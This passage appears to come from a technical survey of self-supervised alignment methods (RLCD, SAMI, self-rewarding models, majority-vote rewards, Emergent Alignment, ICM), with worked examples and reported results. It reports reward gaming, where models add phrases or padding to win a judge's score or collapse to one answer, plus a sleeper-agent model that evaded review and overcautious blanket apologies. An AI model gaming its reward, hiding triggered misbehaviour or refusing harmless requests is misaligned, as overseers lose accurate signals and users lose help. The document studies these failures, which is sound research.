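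The exemplars dealt only with harmlessness, and training with them led the 30B version to give nearly everyone the same apology and offer to ask questions, including a user who had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. GPT-4 rated this version less harmful than RLCD's model in 58% of comparisons, but less helpful in 57%.

A reward model's agreement with Anthropic's labels is also a poor predictor of how the trained model will behave. RLAIF's 30B reward model agreed with the harmlessness labels less often than chance, yet people rated the model trained with it almost as harmless as RLCD's.

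People supplied RLCD's descriptions and most of its training conversations, and the pretrained model generated both the good and the bad responses. A search set the number of training steps and the strength of the penalty by scoring candidates with RLCD's own reward model, so a fault in that reward model could also have affected when training stopped.

### SAMI: making an answer reveal its principles

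RLCD still needs someone to specify which prompt is the good one, and it needs a separate reward model. SAMI, which Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, needs neither. They hypothesize that a pretrained model already weakly connects a written principle to the behavior it describes, and SAMI strengthens that connection directly.

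SAMI trains the model to increase mutual information, which here measures how much an answer reveals about which principles were in the prompt. If the model answers the same way whatever the principles are, the mutual information is zero.

For the dialogue experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote a helpful principle, a harmless principle and an opposite for each. The opposite of the helpful principle is to give "vague and ambiguous responses", and the opposite of the harmless one is to give uncensored answers that disregard ethics and the law. Combining one version of each principle gives four possible constitutions. For every question, the program draws two constitutions and the model answers under each. The program then calculates how probable each answer is under each of the two constitutions.

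Training raises the average, over the constitutions, of

½ × log [P(its answer | constitution) / average P(any of the answers | constitution)]
+ ½ × log [P(its answer | constitution) / average P(its answer | any of the constitutions)]

The first term compares the answers under one constitution. The second compares the constitutions for one answer. With two constitutions, the ratio in the second term is twice the probability GeDi would calculate if it used the constitutions as control codes. The whole expression estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, which is too hard to calculate exactly.

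Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. The model recommends a locksmith under the harmless constitution and gives instructions under the opposite one. Any complete answer has a tiny probability, so the table shows the probabilities in an arbitrary unit, since only their ratios matter.

| | Answer recommending a locksmith | Answer giving instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless constitution | 4 | 2 |
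| Opposite constitution | 1 | 3 |

Under the harmless constitution, the matching answer has a value of 4 and the two answers average 3, which gives log(4/3) = 0.29. The same calculation for the opposite constitution gives log(3/2) = 0.41. Down the columns, it gives log(4/2.5) = 0.47 for the locksmith answer and log(3/2.5) = 0.18 for the instructions. The four results average 0.34. The maximum for two constitutions is log 2, or 0.69, which the model approaches as the mismatched entries, 2 and 1, shrink toward zero relative to the others.

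Opposite constitutions help because they make the answers differ. If the two constitutions were similar, all four entries would be nearly equal at the start, and training would have little difference to amplify.

SAMI's objective does not identify one constitution as better than another. It trains the model to give lock-picking instructions under the second constitution as much as to recommend a locksmith under the first. The trained model is therefore better at following whichever principles it receives, so someone still has to supply good ones. Fränken and colleagues did not publish the dialogue answers they generated, because some were harmful.

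### SAMI's results and the input behind them

Mistral-7B trained for only two steps in the first round, four in the second and six in the third, with 128 questions per step. Each round started again from the original model but used answers written by the model from the previous round.

GPT-4 judged which of two answers better followed the desired principles, on 250 questions per test. The table gives win rates after the third round. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions, wrote the principles for the summaries.

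| Model and task | Against its starting model | Against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, helpfulness questions | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B, harmlessness questions | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 71% | 47% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, summaries | 63% | 65% |

With 250 questions, a win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. SAMI clearly improved on the starting models, but its win rates of 54% and 47% against the instruct model are not clearly different from 50%. Mixtral is larger than Mistral-7B-Instruct and was already slightly ahead of it before SAMI training.

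When Claude wrote the summary principles instead, the win rates against the starting models changed little, to 70% and 62%. The principle writer does not seem to need much skill, at least for principles as simple as "concise" and "comprehensive".

In a third experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on 15 summarization principles, including requests for pirate jargon and emojis, and held back five others for testing. When the trained model reasoned about the principles before writing, its summaries beat the starting model's 68% of the time on the principles from training and 67% on the new ones. Training had apparently made it better at applying principles in general.

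SAMI used no preference labels or demonstrations, but people made several choices that affected the answers. The researchers shortened Claude's dialogue principles by hand. They also discarded every dialogue answer that began with "I'm sorry" to keep the model from becoming evasive, which is a judgment about what a good refusal looks like. The prompt for summaries included a template in which a user writes "Thank you for this great summary!" and praises the assistant for following the principles. The questions came from Anthropic's dialogue data and from Reddit posts.

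Mistral-7B also seems to have learned a good deal about assistants before SAMI. When asked about pranks with a pen, the original model responded, "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide any information on pranks involving pens." A model trained only on ordinary prose would be unlikely to write that, so Mistral-7B's pretraining text probably included chatbot answers.

### Answers that are distinguishable but no better

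An answer can show which constitution it was written under without following that constitution any better. In the lock example, suppose each answer kept the same advice but added a phrase that made it ten times less likely under the wrong constitution. The mismatched entries would fall from 2 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.1, and the objective would rise from 0.34 to 0.65, close to its maximum.

Some of the published answers appear to show this. The helpful principle is that responses should be "detailed and insightful". When asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the trained model introduced its answer as "a detailed and insightful recipe", but the recipe was much like the starting model's. Its refusal to suggest illegal pranks included the phrase "As per the constitution", although a user would not know which constitution this was. Several answers began with thanks for the question, much like the openings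 that RLCD's model learned. Quoting a principle is an easy way to make an answer identifiable, and a judge who looks for signs of the principle may reward it too.

The objective also favors longer answers. Dialogue answers grew longer over the three rounds, so the researchers calculated separate win rates for answers that were longer than the starting model's and answers that were not, then averaged the two. If training goes on too long, the model produces what Fränken and colleagues call "gibberish". They prevented this mainly by training for only a few steps. Adding a KL penalty did not help in their early tests.

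*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) measured the difference between following principles and giving better answers. This small project trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of tasks, using pairs of opposite principles such as "think step by step" and "emit a concise final answer". One version was trained only to imitate good answers. Two others were trained further, one with SAMI and the other with DPO.

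When GPT-4 judged how well the answers followed the principles, SAMI beat imitation in 58% of comparisons and DPO in 57.5%. When GPT-4 judged overall quality without seeing the principles, every win rate among the three models was between 49% and 51%. Govande finds this unsurprising, because SAMI magnifies differences the model can already produce and has no separate measure of quality.

On grade-school mathematics, SAMI raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while training the model simply to imitate the step-by-step answers raised it by 3.2. The principles in that experiment concerned reasoning step by step and writing in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. Govande suggests that SAMI optimized for typesetting as much as for reasoning, since its objective weights both equally, even though reasoning matters more for getting correct answers.

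Govande also had to abandon using the pretrained Llama model's own answers in the first experiment because they contained too little signal. The already aligned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the training data instead. SAMI can only strengthen an existing connection, and the pretrained model's was apparently too weak for these tasks.

### Contrasting prompts and the model's internal activations

Researchers can also use contrasting prompts to find where a model represents a trait. While it processes text, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". To find one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and to show its opposite, then calculate

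persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The model's weights stay the same.

Careless prompts cause the same problem here as in RLCD. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLexSteer* that if the two sets of prompts also differ in length, syntax or format, the vector may represent those differences instead of the intended concept. Their automated method, which builds vectors from lists of clue words, discards any pair of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.

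A model may also refuse to write the bad responses needed for the contrast. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write any evil answers. They had to extract the vector from a fine-tuned variant, and it still worked on the original. RLCD would presumably have the same problem if its starting model refused to give harmful responses.

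Researchers can also use persona vectors to check how early in pretraining a model acquires these contrasts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from 17 checkpoints from Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. Pretrained models do not reliably follow instructions, so the prompts described a character named Alex, who either meant harm or did not, and asked what Alex would do in some situation. Unlike RLCD, the procedure used a judge model to check each answer, and the researchers kept only coherent answers that showed the intended trait.

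They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The developers of Olmo 3 added instruction data much later, in midtraining, so that data cannot be the source of these directions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, report a related result for Google's Gemma 2 27B. When they fed the same role-played answers to its pretrained and assistant versions, the main directions separating the roles were nearly identical.

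The early vectors in Olmo 3 were still rough. Their cosine similarity to the vectors at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Traits also developed at different rates. The evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

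## Models that grade their own answers over repeated rounds

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers, trained it on the grades, and used the new model to write and grade answers in the next round. They argue that human preferences limit how good a separate, fixed reward model can be, whereas a judge that is part of the model might improve with it. SAMI also repeats its training, for three rounds, but it uses no judge, and each round starts again from the original model.

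### Three rounds of self-rewarding

The researchers started from the pretrained LLaMA-2-70B and from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations in which people had also ranked the answers. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 top-ranked answers and on 1,630 examples of grading. The gradings came from a version of the model trained only on the answers, and the researchers kept those that put answers in the same order as the human rankings. They call the result M1. A round of self-rewarding then works as follows:

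1. LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's finished assistant, writes new prompts modeled on earlier ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the program averages the grades.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The grading prompt awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, a clear and well-organized answer from an AI assistant's perspective, and expert quality. Before any training on gradings, the model agreed with the human ranking of a pair of answers 65.1% of the time using this prompt, but only 26.6% of the time using another five-point prompt that described levels of quality instead of adding up points.

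M1 produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, and M2 produced 6,942 for M3. Yuan and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning as the first of three iterations, so the model trained on its own grades only twice.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
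| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The scores in the first two rows come from GPT-4, and the answers became 2.3 times as long over the same period. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. The later models again did better, but human raters can also favor longer answers.

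The model became a slightly better judge over the two rounds of self-rewarding, with its agreement with human rankings rising by three percentage points. Earlier training on gradings filtered using human rankings had already raised agreement by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%, so human preferences accounted for most of the improvement.

Training also used outside models. LLaMA-2-Chat, which had been trained on more than a million human preference labels, wrote the prompts, though in a further test the model being trained could write them itself. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared checkpoints during training to decide when to stop.

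The method barely helped with mathematics and logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that it mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics, and instead has the model judge solutions step by step. Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate safety and tried only one starting model.

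### What the theory proves about a poor start

If a model starts out as a poor judge, one would expect it to train on poor grades and stay poor. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, argue that repetition can free it from a bad start. Their mathematical version of the method has no grading prompt. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting this reward into the formula from the first section gives

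new probability = old probability^(1 + β) / Z

so each round makes likely answers likelier. Fu and colleagues measure a model's starting condition with a number κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is always one half, κ is 2. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers, κ is 1,000.

Their lower bound concerns a single round. For any self-rewarding algorithm, there is a hard problem on which the new model often remains unsure. The share of prompts where it gives its top answer a probability of one half or less is at least about

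√(κ₀ × log |Π| / n)

Here κ₀ describes the initial model, n is the number of training examples per round, and |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. When κ₀ is about as large as n, one round cannot reliably make the model confident.

The upper bound concerns T rounds. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

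1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The constant c is the lowest probability of the top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets depends on the initial model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the best model under the training objective is among those available, that c and γ stay above zero throughout, and that the KL penalty has a suitable strength.

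In both theorems, "failure" means low confidence in the model's own top answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. At β = 1, each round squares the odds, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, which is an improvement by the theorem's measure. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and do not fit it to any outside preference. The later rounds use the same reward, so they add no information about correctness either.

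The claim about poor starts is also weaker than it looks, because c covers the initial model too. No top answer can have a starting probability below c, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the term that decays is never larger than the one that remains. With c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 50, the sum in brackets is 10 + 7.1 for one round and approaches 10 after many. Under these definitions, further rounds can at most halve the bound, and the remaining term still depends on how uncertain the model was at the start.

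The theory explains how repeated rounds can turn a model that spreads probability over many answers into one that strongly favors its top answers. This is useful if those answers are mostly right, which the theorems do not establish.

### A judge with a fixed bias

A judge that grades answers could in principle correct a model's mistakes, but its own biases also accumulate over the rounds. Suppose a model gives either brief answers, which are correct and deserve 1 point, or padded answers, which contain an error and deserve 0. The judge marks the error correctly but adds 1.5 points for padding, so padded answers score half a point higher than brief ones. The model pads 10% of its answers at first. Each round applies a KL penalty relative to the latest model, with β = 1, so each round multiplies the odds of padding by exp(0.5), or about 1.65.

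| Round | Padded answers | Judge's average score | Deserved average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 15% | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 23% | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.29 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 94% | 1.47 | 0.06 |

The judge's scores rise throughout, so anyone watching only those would think training was going well. The judge never gets worse. The problem is that the penalty starts afresh each round, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 10. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, padding would stay at 15% after any number of rounds.

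Inconsistent errors do much less damage. If the judge added 1.5 points for padding on half the questions and subtracted 1.5 on the other half, the effects on the model's overall tendency to pad would cancel out, and padding would fall to 4% after one round and 1.5% after two.

Self-preference is one possible source of consistent bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model judging medical answers ranked its own more favorably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that the judges were responding to the text rather than the label. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* used pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that more capable models were often no fairer. Having judges compare answers on separate dimensions reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

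When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for the judge's uncertainty, only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. With this control, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers on AlpacaEval, but the excess was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 11.9 at 32 billion.

In self-rewarding, however, the model writes all the candidate answers, so a uniform bonus for its own text would cancel out. Self-preference can change the choice only if the judge favors the answers most typical of the model. It would then act much like the reward in Fu and colleagues' theory, making likely answers more likely.

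### When the judge gets worse

Training a model on its own grades also changes how it grades, because the same weights produce both the answers and the grades. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Yuan and colleagues' method on safety questions, using GPT-5 to score both the answers and the model's own verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similar answer quality, at 89.9% and 88.6%. After three rounds, the 8B model had risen to 92.2% and the 3B model had fallen to 45.4%. At the start, the 8B model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the 3B model.

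The two models differ in more than judging, so Zhu and colleagues also changed the larger model's verdicts directly. Randomly reversing some of its correct verdicts lowered its initial agreement with GPT-5. At 80.6% agreement, the quality of its answers barely changed over three rounds. At 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 percentage points, and at 17.0% it fell from 89.9% to 11.6%. Correcting mistaken verdicts instead raised quality to 95.6%. The smaller model showed a similar transition at different levels of agreement, so developers have no general threshold to apply.

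They then repeated the experiment with the same first round but a frozen judge. In the run that began at 72.1% agreement, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points by the third round when the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 points when it was frozen. The corrupted labels therefore did little direct harm, and most of the loss came in later rounds, when the model trained on a worse judge's verdicts.

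Zhu and colleagues also tried protecting the judge without freezing it. They took 16 sample answers, worked out which changes to the weights would alter the model's verdicts on them, and halved that part of every update. Llama-3.2-3B then finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, which was still below its starting point.

### Majority agreement as the reward

In mathematics, a model can be rewarded for agreement among its own answers instead of grading them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded every solution that reached it. At its best, the model scored about twice as well on held-out competition problems as it had before training. On two of the three training sets, this peak performance matched that of reinforcement learning with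 the true answers.

On the third, a collection of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped at the same time. Its outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, but knowing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

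*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, when asked how to prepare a sugar solution, correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a physics problem. Because all its attempts ended in 0, each received full reward.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show why majority rewards tend to reinforce a wrong answer on a problem considered alone. They apply the reward formula from the first section, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other answer. At β = 1, the majority answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64 after one full round of training and to 0.83 after two, whether or not the answer is correct. As long as the same answer stays in the majority, its probability approaches 1.

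The researchers also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using only its confidence in its own solutions as the reward. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more certain of the answer it already favored.

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer sometimes fixed its answers to other problems, even when the majority answers were mostly wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines many problems, and at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong majority answers tend to be wrong in different ways, so their effects cancel. In five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update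 from true answers.

To test this, they corrupted true labels in two ways and scored how closely the resulting update matched the direction of the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule that penalized the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the score fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. These results agree with the padded-answers example and with Zhu and colleagues' finding that random errors did little harm in the first round.

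The model learned less from majority votes than from true answers. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy on mathematics problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and 26.2 with true answers. But when Wilson and colleagues scored the most common answer from 64 attempts, accuracy rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority votes, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Training on majority votes had mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently. The reward also overstated the model's real accuracy, by a margin that grew from 9 percentage points to 15.

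Performance declines in longer training runs, even with careful tuning. He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's confidence or agreement with itself, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding high probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty led to repetition. When majority votes determined the reward, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems improved results somewhat on other tests, even though almost all the majority answers were wrong.

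Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why training on more problems can make collapse more likely. In Ding's simplified model, the preference for an answer on each problem has a part specific to that problem and a part that all problems share, such as a general leaning toward 0. With N problems, each specific part receives only 1/N of the training, while every problem trains the shared part. If many problems are still undecided, a slight shared leaning tips a few more votes its way, which strengthens it further. With a larger N, each problem settles on its own answer more slowly, so the shared leaning has longer to grow. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, Ding's predictions of which individual runs would collapse were poorly calibrated.

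Self-grading works better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. trained models on arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target, then asked the same models to check the results. Accuracy kept improving, although the checks temporarily became less reliable. The pretrained model needed the right checking prompt, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both prompts tested. Answers to questions about ethics or helpfulness are rarely this easy to check.

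### Emergent Alignment: one question to a frozen copy

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, applies self-grading to ethics and keeps the judge frozen. The method is meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing code that hacks, makes it behave unethically on unrelated subjects. During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model reviews each output by answering a question such as "Is my motive, reasoning, and result ethical?" If the answer is no, the method generates an ethical alternative and makes a pair from the two. Training then minimizes

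total loss = loss on the task + 0.1 × DPO loss on the ethical pairs

Kolář fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on the hacking task. A larger Qwen3 model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment. Over five runs, the fine-tuned model averaged 91 out of 100 with Emergent Alignment, slightly above the 90 it scored with a method that steers its internal activations. It scored 87 with a version of Constitutional AI and 85 with no protection.

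The scoring scale makes even the six-point gain hard to interpret. Kolář found that the judge gave scores of 85 or 90 to harmless answers it merely disagreed with, so some of the gain may reflect agreement between two related models. The method preserved the fine-tuned model's behavior elsewhere, but the model still learned the harmful hacking task as well as it did without the ethical review.

Changing the question made almost no difference. Kolář tried "what would Jesus do?", the standard of a reasonable, law-abiding person, and Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, both alone and with an additional law. Since such different texts gave similar results, the standard the model applied probably came mostly from its earlier training. But all of them are standards of good conduct, so the comparison can't show whether the model could follow a standard it had not already learned.

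The bad examples were essential, because training only on ethical alternatives failed. Yuan and colleagues had also found that adding pairs of good and bad answers to the training data helped their model, but adding only its best answers did not.

Kolář argues that if the original model is ethical, each stronger model trained this way will be too. A frozen copy avoids the deterioration that Zhu and colleagues measured, but it still fails to recognize any wrongs that the original model missed. Kolář accepts that the model will probably fail where people could not state a rule themselves. The method also missed a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger, because its answers were unobjectionable while the trigger was absent. Once the trigger had activated the bad behavior, the review detected it and training corrected it.

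## Training on labels chosen for consistency alone: Internal Coherence Maximization

Emergent Alignment relies on the model's answer to an ethical question. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), introduced by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, can work with less. It can use a one-sentence specification, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which a pretrained model labels true or false for many pairs of responses. The model is given no principles defining "harmless" and no correctly labeled examples. ICM searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model, then trains the model on them. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation because it aims to bring out a concept the model already has, without any outside labels.

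### Scoring a set of labels

ICM gives a set D of labeled statements the score

U(D) = α × [sum over all statements of log P(label | statement, all other labeled statements)] − number of contradictions

To get each probability, the program puts the other labeled statements into a prompt as examples, adds the statement in question, and records the probability the model assigns to its label. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. It is high when the labels follow a pattern the model can infer from some of them and apply to the rest. Simple rules define the contradictions. Two different answers to one math problem cannot both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B is not better than A. The researchers initially set α to 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was too slow.

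They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on the automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table shows the calculation for four ways of labeling them, with invented probabilities and α = 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

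| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Sum of logs | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

Among the labelings without contradictions, the first scores highest. The second reverses every label and follows an equally regular pattern. It scores lower only because the model associates the word "harmless" with honesty more than with lying. If a made-up word replaced "harmless", the two labelings would presumably score about the same.

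The last row has the best score of all. A model that sees "true" after every exemplar expects another "true", and at α = 50 four contradictions cost very little. This would explain why Wen and colleagues found many contradictions left over when they only maximized the score. It resembles the collapse under majority-vote rewards. Their program therefore also repairs contradictions directly. It works as follows:

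1. Label eight randomly chosen statements at random.
2. Pick a statement, labeled or not, favoring unlabeled ones that could contradict a statement already labeled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
4. Where two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the best-scoring one.
5. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T).

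T starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. The program keeps a change that lowers U by 5 with a probability of 61% at the start and about 1% after 2,560 steps. Keeping some of these changes helps the search escape labelings that no single change can improve. The program can also correct early mistakes, because a labeled statement can come up again. Starting a search with entirely wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

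### Results against human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks with about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples each. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to grade-school math problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, and the test labels are the majority view of four people. They used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B model for the other two. The table also includes an older unsupervised method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a claim and its denial get confident, opposite scores.

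| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the pretrained model with a prompt) | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| CCS | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Correct labels, or one person's label per pair for Alpaca | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |

On the first two tasks, models trained on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models trained on correct labels. On Alpaca, ICM's labels beat human labels, but a single crowdworker had labeled each pair, and the test measured agreement with a group. The result is weak evidence of how ICM would compare with carefully checked human labels.

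In a fourth task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators scored 60% on a sample of 100 pairs. Wen and colleagues chose the task because models are much better at it than people, which is the situation they developed ICM for.

The researchers then used ICM to train an assistant. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labeled which output in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. The examples were too long to fit together in one prompt, so a modified version of ICM repeatedly fine-tuned the model on part of the labels and had it relabel the rest. The researchers then trained two assistants with reinforcement learning on 250,000 episodes, one using this reward model and the other using a reward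 model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

The two assistants scored about the same on average. The unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored them, so the comparison measures how well each assistant met a standard Anthropic had already built. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary, reported that an unsupervised assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart, so the advantage over human labels shrank with the stronger model.

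The reward models show the same pattern. With Haiku, training on ICM labels worked slightly better than training on 5,000 human labels. With Sonnet, it worked worse on average, mainly because the larger model learned from the human labels to handle two difficult test sets on which most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task for ICM to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. It can bring out a concept only if the concept is salient, meaning that the model readily connects it with the task description.

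People therefore still have to supply the examples to label, the rules about contradictions, and a description that the model will interpret as they intend. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM with Constitutional AI to label which response follows a written principle more closely. They say people would still have to check how the model interprets the principle.

### How much simpler methods achieve

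Most of ICM's elaborate search may be unnecessary on these tasks. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ICM's ingredients separately on the same datasets. They measured how much each method closed the gap between the model without exemplars or training and the model given correct labels.

| Method | Share of the gap closed by prompting | Share closed by fine-tuning |
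|---|---|---|
| Exemplars with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Exemplars with random labels show the model the kind of question and the form of the answer, but contain no information about which answers are right. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled exemplar brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labeled exemplars. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones.

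Bootstrapping closes most of the remaining gap. The model labels a batch of examples without help, the program uses those labels as exemplars for a second batch, and the second batch provides exemplars for the final test. Between rounds, the program removes contradictions by keeping the answer the model is most confident about and marking the competing answers false. The procedure doesn't search for the most mutually predictable labels, but it may increase mutual predictability indirectly, since the model predicts each new label from earlier ones.

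Most of ICM's gain on these tests seems to come from showing the model the task and then letting it build on its own answers, with contradictions removed. Some of the gain may also come from a poor baseline. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy on the blog posts without examples, compared with 65% in the original paper, and they suspect that prompt formatting explains part of the difference.

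The TruthfulQA result has a more serious flaw, because the rule about contradictions used the correct answers. If two answers to the same question had the same correct label, the rule required the model to give them the same label. One question asks for the largest city in Europe that isn't a national capital, and the candidates include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule requires the model to label them all true or all false. If the model correctly labels one false, the rule makes the other three labels correct too.

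Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. As with majority-vote rewards, knowing when to stop would have required correct labels. ICM is also slow because each step reruns the model on every labeled example. Labeling 256 examples with the 70B model took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

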